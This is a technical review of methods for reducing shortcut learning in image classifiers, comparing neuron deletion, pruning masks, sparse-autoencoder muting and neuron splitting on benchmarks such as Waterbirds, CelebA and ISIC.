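Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) write in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* that muting a network's neurons directly would reduce performance "catastrophically", because most neurons encode both core and spurious attributes. They report no test of this, and mute the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. Le and colleagues didn't test it either, because they deleted the neurons that looked least mixed.

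Other results suggest that the damage can be much milder, at least if the last layer is refitted. On ISIC, DFR deleted most of the ResNet-18's neurons largely regardless of their s-scores, so if mid-range scores indicate mixing, many of the deleted neurons were mixed. Yet average accuracy fell only from 85% to 79%. Qiu and colleagues' Waterbirds network also classified the bird almost as accurately after losing the neurons useful for both attributes, apparently even without a refit.

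Some deletions do not measurably change accuracy. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) gives each neuron a verbal label and then deletes all neurons with a given label. In a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures showing types of land use, 42% of the neurons in the last block had the label "fishing". Deleting them left the accuracy of all ten classes unchanged to the second decimal place. These neurons were probably inactive on the EuroSAT pictures, so the result is not evidence that a network can lose neurons it uses and remain as accurate.

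Deleting a few well-chosen channels can have a larger effect. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) deleted one to three channels from anywhere in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing for each group the channels with the largest gradient of that group's loss. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points in the majority groups, but by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups, equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

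You et al. interpret this as a sign that a few channels memorise the minority pictures. They report that deletion usually lowered training accuracy on the minority groups while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. Part of the contrast may have a simpler explanation. The network classified only 48% of the landbirds on water correctly, so many of those pictures probably lie close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the prediction. In either case, researchers should measure the effect of a deletion on new pictures, not on the training set.

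None of these experiments deleted neurons that a swap test had shown to be mixed, so the claim that deleting such neurons is catastrophic has not been tested directly. The available evidence is against it for networks with many redundant neurons and a refitted last layer.

### Cutting connections deeper in the network

It may be possible to delete only some of the connections from earlier neurons to a neuron at the end of the encoder. Suppose a neuron computes 3*h*₁ + 2*h*₂, where *h*₁ responds to the lesion and *h*₂ to the patch. Deleting the neuron removes both signals, but deleting only the connection from *h*₂ leaves a neuron that responds just to the lesion. This avoids the dilemma if the two attributes are still separate somewhere earlier in the network.

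Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, designed PruSC, which searches for such connections without group labels. It relies on the observation that pictures with the same shortcut often have similar neuron values.

1. Sort the training pictures into eight clusters by their neuron values.
2. Select about a tenth of the training set, with equally many pictures from each class. Include the pictures that ended up in a cluster dominated by another class, since these are likely to belong to minority groups, and draw the rest evenly from the clusters.
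3. Freeze all the network's weights and learn a mask that decides which of them to keep.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the selected pictures for a few epochs.

The mask in step 3 minimises

classification loss + α × (sum of the keep values) + β × contrastive loss

The middle term removes weights that the network doesn't need. The contrastive loss falls when a picture's neuron values become more similar to those of pictures from the *same class* in other clusters, and less similar to those of pictures in its *own cluster*. For example, if benign lesions with and without patches form two clusters, this loss favours removing the connections that keep them apart.

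PruSC assumes that the clusters follow the shortcut. On CelebA, with eight clusters, 97.3% of pictures matched the majority gender of their cluster, and 97.0% matched its majority hair colour. The clusters therefore followed gender, the shortcut, only slightly more closely than hair colour, the class. They may still be useful, because the method requires the pictures of one class to fall into several clusters that differ in the shortcut.

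The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50s. DCWP is an earlier masking method that also works without group labels.

| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| Last layer refitted on PruSC's selected pictures | 67.7% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
| DCWP | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
| PruSC | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| DFR (needs group labels) | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |

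The second row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same pictures as PruSC but leaves the encoder unchanged. PruSC did better by 7 to 26 points, so changing the encoder clearly helped. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from deletion, since step 4 also changes the remaining weights.

In the 2025 paper, Le and colleagues applied PruSC to their ISIC ResNet-18, removing 48% of the network's weights and 65% of those in the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 73%, and the average s-score fell from 0.40 to 0.18. They take the lower score as a sign that the network uses the shortcut less. That may be right, but DFR did about as well while leaving the average almost unchanged, so high worst-group accuracy evidently doesn't require a low average. The score is also zero for a neuron that no longer responds to anything, and removing about half the weights may well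 have left some neurons in that state.

### Why the mask needs minority pictures

DCWP comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, who also analysed why a mask learned on biased data tends to keep the shortcut. In their model, one core input always equals the label, and each of *D* spurious inputs agrees with it with probability *p*. A trained linear classifier has a weight for each input, and α<sub>i</sub> is the ratio of spurious weight *i* to the core weight. The mask keeps the core weight with probability π<sub>core</sub> and spurious weight *i* with probability π<sub>i</sub>. Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on the training error that falls as

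π<sub>core</sub> + (2*p* − 1)(α₁π₁ + … + α<sub>D</sub>π<sub>D</sub>)

grows. For *p* = 0.95 the factor in front of the spurious terms is 0.9, so keeping the spurious weights lowers the bound almost as effectively as if the shortcut were always right. On test data with *p* = 0.5 the factor is zero and only the core weight helps. This is a statement about bounds, and the errors themselves could behave differently.

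An experiment on Colored-MNIST is consistent with the analysis. When only 0.5% of the training pictures had an unusual colour, an earlier method that learned its mask on the ordinary training data reached 61.0% accuracy on balanced test data, slightly below the 62.4% of a network with standard training. DCWP reached 93.4%. It first trains a deliberately biased network, treats the pictures that this network gets wrong as minority pictures, and shows them more often while learning the mask.

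Park and colleagues also separated the effect of deletion from the effect of showing minority pictures more often, using a version with 1% unusual colours and a weaker training procedure.

| Minority pictures shown more often in retraining | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| Yes | 73.2% | 84.8% |

Deleting weights raised worst-group accuracy by 7 to 12 points, while changing the retraining data raised it by 30 to 35. On CelebA, deletion raised the full method's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 79.3%. This is good evidence that deleting weights can help even apart from the change in data.

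That choice is also DCWP's weak point. In the comparison with PruSC, the networks given standard training classified about 99% of their training pictures correctly, which left too few mistakes to learn from. To find enough mistakes, Le and colleagues had to use versions of the networks saved earlier in training. On Waterbirds, DCWP did worse than standard training.

### Learning a mask with one group left out

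In the 2025 paper, Le and colleagues used masks to test whether the ISIC network has separate parts for the patch and the lesion. They froze the network's weights and learned a mask on training data that lacked one of the three groups. If no picture has a patch, connections that only detect patches don't help classification, so a penalty on kept weights should remove them.

| Mask learned | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch pasted in |
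|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Without benign lesions with patches | 93% or 99% | 93% or 99% | 49% | 45% |
| Without benign lesions without patches | 18% | 99% | 87% | 62% |

With the mask learned without patches, the patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by only 4 points. The drop had been 20 points before the s-score deletions and 19 after them. But the mask also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions *without* a patch by 8 points. Le and colleagues conclude that the removed part of the network carried information about both the patch and malignancy, so removing it poses the same dilemma as removing a single mixed neuron.

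Whether this follows depends on the accuracy for the two benign groups, which the paper reports as 93% in its bar chart and 99% in its text. If 93% is right, accuracy on lesions without a patch rose by one point for benign ones and fell by eight for malignant ones, so the network became worse at telling the two apart. If 99% is right, the benign accuracy rose by seven points, which nearly cancels the malignant fall. That fall would then be mostly a shift towards predicting "benign", with little or no lesion information lost. Part of the fall may also come from pruning itself, because the paper doesn't report a mask learned on all three groups with the same number of weights removed.

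The last row is even harder to interpret. Le and colleagues attribute the drop from 92% to 18% to the loss of a component that encodes the benign class. But the data for this mask contained only benign lesions with patches and malignant lesions without them, so the patch alone predicted every label. A network left with the patch detector and little else would also classify most pictures without a patch as malignant. On those pictures, the average accuracy of the two classes fell to 52.5%, close to guessing. The rise to 62% for malignant lesions with pasted patches doesn't fit this explanation as well, unless the network distinguished pasted patches from original ones.

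### Finding neurons from the network's mistakes

*NeuronTune* takes another approach to missing group labels. For each class and each neuron, it computes

score = (median value on pictures of the class that the network got wrong) − (median value on those it got right)

The idea is that a neuron with high values on misclassified pictures probably contributed to the mistakes. Most misclassified waterbirds are on land, for example, so a neuron that responds to land will have a high score for waterbirds. The method marks a neuron as biased if its score is above zero for at least one class. It sets all marked neurons to zero, refits the last layer on an equal number of pictures from each class, and repeats the process.

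The paper doesn't claim that this separates core from spurious neurons, because it expects most neurons to be mixed. For example, a mixed neuron might have the value 6 + 5*c* + *s*, where *c* and *s* are again +1 or −1 for the bird and the background. If the network misclassifies exactly the mismatched pictures, the neuron's value is 12 on correctly classified waterbirds and 10 on misclassified ones, for a score of −2. For landbirds the values are 0 and 2, for a score of +2, so the method deletes the neuron. The score reflects only the background, even though the bird has five times as much influence on the neuron's value.

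In this idealised case, the method deletes every mixed neuron and keeps only those that ignore the background. In practice, the network may also misclassify some landbirds as waterbirds because they look like waterbirds. A pure waterbird neuron will then also have a high value on those mistakes, and the method may delete it. The paper also found that some of the neurons with the lowest scores for landbirds represent features of the bird together with land backgrounds, so a low score for a class does not show that a neuron is pure.

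If losing mixed neurons were catastrophic, this method should fail, but it works well. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without the deletions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Refit on training data, no deletion | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Refit on training data, with deletion | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
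| Refit on half the validation data, with deletion | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Deleting the neurons judged spurious added 29 points on CelebA and about 9 on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but only one on CivilComments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 94.4%, a drop similar to DFR's. The neurons that the method kept evidently held enough information about the bird.

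The deletions have to be complete. On CelebA, the paper also multiplied the marked neurons by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 instead of zero. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 71.5% and 73.1%, compared with 73.0% without any suppression and 87.3% with full deletion. A refit can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the weight five times as large. Deletion helps here because it stops the refit from using these neurons again, which it would otherwise do because the shortcut still helps it fit the data.

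The method needs no group labels, but its results depend on which pictures it uses to find the neurons. When it found them from mistakes on the training set instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the network having memorised the training pictures. The Waterbirds validation set also has far more pictures with mismatched backgrounds, which probably helps too.

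The experiments are a better reason to trust the method than the paper's proof that it brings a biased linear network closer to an unbiased one. The proof relies on an assumption that is hard to accept, that every neuron contains core and spurious components of nearly equal strength. Any weighted sum of such neurons should then also contain the two in nearly equal amounts, but the proof starts from a network that gives the shortcut a weight close to 1 and the core attribute a weight close to 0. Even under these assumptions, the method only raises the weight on the core attribute and doesn't reduce the weight on the shortcut. In the same mathematical model, refitting on data where the shortcut is uninformative would bring the shortcut's weight to zero.

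### A neuron can mislead one class and help another

*NeuronTune* deletes a neuron for all classes if it looks biased for one, on the grounds that, in a well-defined task, such a neuron can't be a core contributor to another class. The mountain neuron that Singla and colleagues found is a counterexample, because it is spurious for marmots and skis but core for volcanoes and valleys. Deleting it might help the network recognise a marmot in a meadow, but would also remove core evidence for volcanoes.

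A spurious attribute may be worth keeping even for a single class. A burning match can be so bright that the matchstick is hardly visible, which makes the flame the best evidence of a match. Singla and colleagues chose their training objective partly with such cases in mind. Among the five neurons that contribute most to each ImageNet class, they counted 630 spurious neuron-class pairs out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious. Deleting them for those classes would remove the five largest contributions to each class's score and might leave the network little else to recognise the class by.

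In the EuroSAT network, which classifies satellite pictures, neurons labelled "pink" and "purple" made up 30% of the last block, and deleting them had a much larger effect than deleting the "fishing" neurons. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, classes such as forest, pasture and residential areas depended on them more than annual crops, highways and rivers did. The paper calls these colours spurious because they seem unrelated to the task. But a fall in accuracy shows only that the network used the neurons, and colour may be a legitimate clue to land use.

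With more than two classes, one can delete a neuron's contribution to "marmot" and keep its contribution to "volcano". This is safer than deleting the whole neuron but doesn't make the marmot prediction independent of mountains. In a picture of a marmot on a mountain, the neuron still raises the "volcano" score, which competes with the "marmot" score. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) looks for the single weight in the network whose change most reduces the loss on the worst group. The new value doesn't have to be zero, so this is closer to reweighting than to deletion.

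### When deletion is a reasonable choice

With plenty of group-balanced data, there is little reason to choose neurons for deletion by hand. Refitting the last layer on that data can give any neuron a weight of zero. It can also use a neuron that responds only to the background to subtract the background from a neuron that mixes it with the object, which would be impossible if the background neuron were deleted.

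Deletion makes more sense when the only data available for the refit still pair the object with its usual shortcut. A refit on such data tends to bring the shortcut back, as the results on CelebA show, but it cannot do so through deleted neurons. Deletion may also help when there are too few balanced pictures to determine the weights reliably. In both cases, the remaining neurons have to carry enough core information, and the shortcut should not help with any class that uses the deleted neuron.

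A cautious procedure would be to delete the neurons, refit the last layer, and compare each group's accuracy on new pictures with its accuracy after refitting without deletion. Swapping the shortcut in those pictures would show whether the score still depends on it. If every neuron that responds to the object also responds to the shortcut, deleting neurons can't separate them, and the remaining options are to reweight the neurons or to cut connections at an earlier layer where the two are still separate.

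## Do other coordinates separate the two better than neurons do?

When neurons mix the bird with the background, a researcher can look for directions that separate the two, then keep, delete or reweight those directions instead of neurons. This means rewriting the neuron values in new coordinates. The methods differ mainly in how they find the coordinates and how many labels they need.

### Selecting neurons, with and without a rotation

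In 2023, Darbinyan and colleagues made the first direct comparison on Waterbirds. They used three encoders that had never been trained on Waterbirds: a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and the vision transformer DINOv2. They ranked each encoder's neurons by the attribution difference, which is high for neurons that favour the bird. Then they kept only the top *N* and fitted a last layer to the ordinary, biased training set.

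| Input to the last layer (ResNet-50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| The 100 neurons that favour the bird most | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| The top 300 coordinates after a random rotation | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| The first 20 principal directions of the neurons | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| Label part of a trained autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| The first 20 principal directions of that label part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
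| Reference: all neurons, fitted to pictures with balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

Keeping 100 neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points, and selection still helped with up to about 260 neurons. Some of this gain could come from having fewer weights to fit, since a fit with 2,048 weights and no penalty can pick up chance patterns in the 4,795 training pictures. But keeping only some of the rotated coordinates or principal directions also reduces the number of weights, and both did worse than the full set, so the choice of coordinates matters too.

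The random rotation is the more informative test. It turns each coordinate into a weighted sum of all 2,048 neurons, but a last layer that uses every coordinate could still compute the same scores as before. If the bird and the background had no special relation to the neurons, selecting coordinates would work equally well before and after rotating. Selection worked significantly worse after rotating, for up to 250 coordinates in the ResNet-50 and up to 150 in RegNetY. The neurons of these two networks are therefore partly aligned with the attributes, which makes them better coordinates than random ones, but they are still mixed enough that selection performs well below the reference.

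In DINOv2, by contrast, the neurons had more similar scores, keeping only the top ones lowered accuracy, and the rotation made much less difference. Its neurons seem to separate the bird from the background little better than arbitrary axes would.

### A linear autoencoder with a place for each attribute

To find better axes, Darbinyan and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a network that rewrites its input in another form and then reconstructs the input from it. Theirs uses only weighted sums. It turns the neuron values **z** into three lists: **z**<sub>y</sub> for the label, **z**<sub>c</sub> for the background and **z**<sub>n</sub> for everything else. Together the lists are as long as **z**. Training minimises

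CE(label) + CE + 10 ‖**ẑ** − **z**‖ + 50 HSIC(**z**<sub>y</sub>, **z**<sub>c</sub>)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The first term is low when a weighted sum of **z**<sub>y</sub> predicts the bird, and the second when a weighted sum of **z**<sub>c</sub> predicts the background. The third term compares the neuron values with their reconstruction **ẑ**, so the autoencoder can't discard information the two classifiers don't need. It can store that information in **z**<sub>n</sub>. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two lists depend on each other statistically. Without this last term, **z**<sub>y</sub> could encode the background as well as the bird.

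The independence term would do harm on the original training set, where the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures. Even a perfectly pure **z**<sub>y</sub> and **z**<sub>c</sub> would be strongly dependent there, so the penalty would push the autoencoder to damage one of them. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeated minority pictures until all four groups were the same size. This requires a group label for every training picture, but no bird masks.

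A last layer fitted to **z**<sub>y</sub> alone reached 78.7%. Keeping only the 20 directions along which **z**<sub>y</sub> varies most raised this to 81.7%, presumably because the autoencoder had already reduced the background's share of the variation. On the original neurons, the same selection lowered the result to 51.3%. This agrees with Holstege and colleagues' finding that shortcuts tend to lie along high-variance directions.

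The label part also beat neuron selection in DINOv2. Selection had failed there, but a linear change of coordinates still helped, which I take as the clearest sign in the study that mixing can depend on the choice of axes. In RegNetY, the label part did about as well as neuron selection, so that network's neurons were already fairly good coordinates.

Some of the ResNet-50 gain could come from ordinary last-layer retraining. The autoencoder's label classifier takes a weighted sum of **z**<sub>y</sub>, which is itself a weighted sum of the original neurons, and it learns from pictures upsampled to balance the groups. Fitting a last layer directly to the same pictures would show how much of the gain comes from retraining, but the published results don't include that fit.

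The encoder can also exceed the 82.9% reference, which Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound. They obtained that figure by cross-validation on the test set, with no penalty on the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR, which uses an ℓ1 penalty, reached 88.7% on the same kind of encoder. Darbinyan and colleagues note that other ways of fitting can find better classifiers. So their coordinates separate the attributes better than neurons do, but a researcher with balanced data can get at least the same accuracy by reweighting the neurons.

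### Does the background simply add to the object?

A linear change of coordinates works best if the encoder's output for a scene is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how closely this holds with 300,000 pictures of objects pasted onto random scenes. They ran the object alone, the background alone and the combined picture through an encoder, then computed the cosine between the combined picture's output and the sum of the other two outputs. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction, though their lengths may differ.

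SigLIP 2 and CLIP, both encoders trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.91 and 0.82. Transformers trained on ImageNet labels scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and DINOv2 scored lowest, at 0.66 or less.

These numbers need a baseline because the outputs for natural pictures tend to point in broadly similar directions, as Zaazou and Thomas mention, and this alone raises the cosine. If three unrelated pictures have pairwise cosines of 0.7, each has a cosine of 0.76 with the sum of the other two. Repeating the measurement with mismatched objects and backgrounds would show how much of each score reflects real additivity. A low score doesn't rule out useful directions, as DINOv2's result with the autoencoder shows.

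Additivity suggests a way to estimate the object's contribution to the encoder's output. Zaazou and Thomas pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the outputs, so that differences between the backgrounds largely cancelled. They retrained the encoder to produce this average for the object on any background. With a new last layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when the training set contained no mismatched pictures. The method changes the encoder as well as the coordinates, and the retraining used birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds.

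*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) kept CLIP's encoder and changed only the coordinates. It decomposed the encoder's output into learned concepts, used text descriptions to find those that matched the background, and rebuilt the output without them. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

### Muting the units of a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* usually looks for its coordinates without any labels. It rewrites the neuron values as a longer list of units *h*₁, *h*₂, …, most of which are zero for any given picture, and reconstructs the neurons as

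**ẑ** = **b** + *h*₁**d**₁ + *h*₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant and each unit has its own direction **d**. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the units' absolute values. The hope is that each unit will come to stand for one property of the picture.

Muting a unit means setting it to zero before the reconstruction, which subtracts its direction from all the neurons at once, and only in pictures where the unit was active. Suppose a malignant lesion adds 1 to each of two neurons, a patch adds −1 to the first and 1 to the second, and the last layer uses only the first neuron as evidence of malignancy. In a picture with both, the patch cancels the lesion's contribution to the first neuron. Deleting that neuron would remove the lesion's contribution too, but muting a unit that represents the patch restores it.

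Ahsan and colleagues applied this to the neurons that feed the last layer.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the neuron values of the training pictures, with λ = 0.7.
2. Take a small set of annotated pictures and compute, for each unit, the correlation between its activation and the presence of the shortcut.
3. Mute the 1% of units with the highest correlations, reconstruct the neurons, and pass them to the original last layer without changing it.

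The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 annotated pictures per group. AlexNet is a much older convolutional network.

| Network and dataset | No repair | Muting, 25 | DFR, 25 | Muting, 200 | DFR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
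| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

With 25 labels per group on ISIC, DFR made the ResNet-50 worse than it was without repair, while muting more than doubled its worst-group accuracy. This is probably because DFR has to fit 2,048 weights to 100 pictures, whereas muting uses the labels only to rank units. Muting also worked when all the annotated pictures came from one class, which makes refitting a last layer impossible. It reached 74.3% with 25 benign lesions with patches and 25 without. Needing only one class could be useful in medicine, where malignant lesions with patches are the hardest pictures to find.

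With 200 labels per group, the advantage is gone. Each group has only 100 test pictures, so the difference between 74.8% and 73.0% is about two pictures. On AlexNet, muting did worse than DFR on Waterbirds at every number of labels, and on ISIC with 100 or more labels per group. A method that uses the same number of pictures from every group did better than DFR on Waterbirds, at 72.1% with 200 labels. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the steady results for the ResNet-50 on ISIC to units that clearly encode the shortcut. If AlexNet's autoencoder on Waterbirds has no such units, muting a few units can't remove the background.

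### What the plateau implies

In the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as the first units were muted, then stayed level until over 70% were muted. Ahsan and colleagues interpret this as a stable separation between shortcut and core units. It at least means that users hardly need to tune the percentage.

But a plateau that long would be surprising if most of the units carried information about the bird. A simpler explanation is that many of them do nothing. The penalty on activity can leave a sparse autoencoder with units that are almost never active, and muting them changes nothing. Other units may be active but have little influence on the score, or duplicate one another. Plotting accuracy against the share of total activity removed, rather than the share of units, would distinguish these cases.

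The ranking also uses the sign of the correlation, so units whose activation rises when the shortcut is present come first. This is natural on ISIC, where a picture either has a patch or doesn't. But every Waterbirds picture has a background, so "presence" has to mean either water or land, and Ahsan and colleagues don't specify which. Units for the other background would be among the last muted. If presence means water, muting the water units doesn't directly reduce the land evidence that causes a network to misclassify waterbirds on land.

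The study also lacks three controls. Reconstructing the neurons without muting anything would show whether the autoencoder's own errors change the accuracy. Muting random units would show whether the ranking matters. Muting raw neurons by the same ranking would show whether the new coordinates matter.

### Two of the missing controls, in CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) includes the last two, for another network. It trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, with 49,152 units, on the 768 numbers that CLIP computes for each tile of a picture. It then muted units whose average activation was higher on pictures with the shortcut than without it. A strict rule set the threshold for muting to maximise both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation pictures. A relaxed rule prioritised worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall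 by up to 4%.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% with the strict rule and to 36.6% with the relaxed one. On CelebA, where gender was the label and hair colour the shortcut, it rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with the strict rule and to 86.7% with the relaxed one. Random units made almost no difference on either dataset.

The raw neurons did worse than the autoencoder's units. On Waterbirds, the strict rule left accuracy unchanged to the second decimal in all twelve layers, which suggests that the search found no useful threshold and muted nothing. On CelebA, muting raw neurons raised worst-group accuracy to 80.6% at best, with the relaxed rule. This is some evidence that muting raw neurons is not always catastrophic, although the search would have rejected any set that did serious damage.

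This is the best evidence so far that deleting sparse units works better than deleting neurons, but some of the gains are tiny. The strict improvement on Waterbirds is 14 of 642 pictures. The CelebA percentages move in steps of 1/180, so that improvement is probably six pictures. Both are also the best results over all layers and several autoencoders. The CelebA result is more convincing than its size suggests, because almost every layer improved while the random controls barely changed.

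Waterbirds may be a poor test for newer encoders. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) left out its shortcut score for this dataset because DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer did not seem to pick up the shortcut. This result probably depends on the classifier placed on top of the encoder, since Zaazou and Thomas report a worst-group accuracy of only 50.9% for SigLIP 2 when it classifies by comparing images with text.

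### Attributes that occur together can share a unit

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a sparse autoencoder with fewer units than there are properties tends to merge correlated properties. A unit that reconstructs two such properties imperfectly leaves less total error than one that reconstructs the first perfectly and ignores the second. This weakness matters for shortcuts in particular because they are correlated with the object.

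An experiment with two artificial properties and a one-unit autoencoder demonstrated this. When the properties were independent, the unit learned only the more common one. When they were positively correlated, it also learned part of the other, unless the sparsity penalty was strong and the correlation weak. With a unit for each property, the autoencoder learned both correctly despite the correlation. In autoencoders trained on language models, merging became much rarer with more units but still occurred even with 65,536.

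We can roughly estimate how strong the effect could be on Waterbirds. Suppose "waterbird" and "water" each add a vector of the same length to the neurons' activations, at right angles to each other, and one unit has to represent both. If we ignore the ReLU and the sparsity penalty, the best direction for the unit is the one along which their sum varies most. With the frequencies in the Waterbirds training set, this direction gives the bird and the water almost equal weight, so the unit would be as mixed as any neuron.

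Ahsan and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the biased training data and don't report how many units it had, so merging may have limited their results, for example on AlexNet. Training the autoencoder on group-balanced pictures should reduce this risk, which is why Darbinyan and colleagues balanced theirs. But the method would then lose its main advantage, which is that it needs few labels.

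Cui and colleagues prove that when neurons hold independent properties in superposition, a sparse autoencoder generally fails to recover the true properties. In one of their examples, three properties have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first neuron's value is the strength of the first property, 0.5, and the second neuron's value is the strength of the second property minus that of the third, 0.2. The best autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second property, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

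Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact if the properties are so rare that two almost never occur together. Every Waterbirds picture shows both a bird and a background, so shortcut data are far from this case and the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't show that recovery must fail there, because bird and background are not independent and need not compete for the same neurons.

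### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

Instead of relearning all the coordinates, one can take a single neuron apart by the signals that reach it from the layer below.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, use this to sort the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most. For each picture, they compute how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, measured as that lower neuron's activation times the gradient. They then cluster pictures with similar contributions and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. They assign a new picture to the virtual neuron whose contributions are most like its own. In one example, a neuron splits into one virtual neuron for lipstick and another for boars. The method doesn't change the network, so it adds no new neurons that could be switched off.

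In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) change the network by splitting feature maps that matter for two classes but draw on different inputs for each. Suppose such a map's incoming connections fall into a set *A* used only for the first class, a set *B* used only for the second, and a shared set *C*. They replace the map with three new ones, computed from *A* + *C*, *B* + *C* and *C*. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives *A* + *B* + *C*, so the network's output doesn't change. In a ResNet-50, one such map responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Across all the maps they split, the new map for a class had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation on pictures of that class, and −9% or −21% on pictures of the other.

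*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron into subunits without using class labels. It clusters single positions in a feature map, or single tiles in a transformer, by the contributions from the layer below. It then assigns each incoming connection to the cluster or clusters where it clearly matters most, or divides it equally among all clusters if none stands out. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron, so classification accuracy on DINOv2 stayed at 84.3%, while most sparse autoencoders lost between one and seven points. An automatic score for how similar the images that most activate a unit are was 36 for the original neurons, 65 for the subunits and 57 for the best sparse autoencoder.

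None of the main experiments in these three papers uses a shortcut benchmark. In the closest test, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed subunits linked to an object, such as a cake, to remove it from a model's description of a photograph. At several levels of removal, this preserved more of the other objects in the description than suppressing original neurons or autoencoder units did. The result is encouraging because objects in one scene occur together, as an object and its shortcut do.

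Shortcuts are a harder case for PURE and for Hesse and colleagues' method than clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues explicitly assume that the properties sharing a map rarely appear together. But the pictures that activate a mixed neuron most strongly usually show bird and water together, so there may be no separate clusters to find. Comparing waterbirds on land with landbirds on water, instead of comparing two classes, might avoid this problem, but it requires group labels.

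DUNE clusters positions, so it is more likely to help on Waterbirds, where one position can lie on the bird and another on the water, than on CelebA, where hair colour and gender share the same pixels. Chew and Wang found similar, nearly pure positions on Dominoes. Repeating Darbinyan and colleagues' selection on DINOv2 with DUNE's subunits in place of neurons would test this.

### A muted shortcut can still be in the encoder

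Muting a unit or giving a direction zero weight stops the shortcut from influencing the score through it, but doesn't remove the information from the encoder. Researchers who work on *unlearning*, which tries to make trained networks forget something, call this suppression, as opposed to deletion, which would remove the information.

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve ways of making a ViT-B/16 forget one class of image. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find units specific to that class, then moved those units in the altered network towards their values in the original one. For most methods, the network could then recognize the "forgotten" class again. One method, for instance, had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, and moving the units restored it to 100%. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout only for a method that resets layers.

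The test favors the suppression hypothesis because it multiplies the difference between the two networks' units by ten. This overshoots the original values and gives the later layers a strong signal from a network that was not made to forget the class. The results therefore show that the later layers can still respond to the class, but not that the earlier layers still detect it. Jang and colleagues also report accuracy only on the forgotten class, so it is unclear whether pictures of other classes would now be classified as birds too.

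Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, checked for this kind of false recovery in a small artificial network that compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and reconstructs them. They placed two properties, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis and trained the network to stop reporting B. After this training, the AUROC for detecting B was 0.505. The AUROC is the probability that an input with B gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Restoring a single constant in the output layer raised it to 0.815, because B still affected a score that the ReLU had cut off at zero. Another change also made the B output larger, but mostly for inputs that contained only A.

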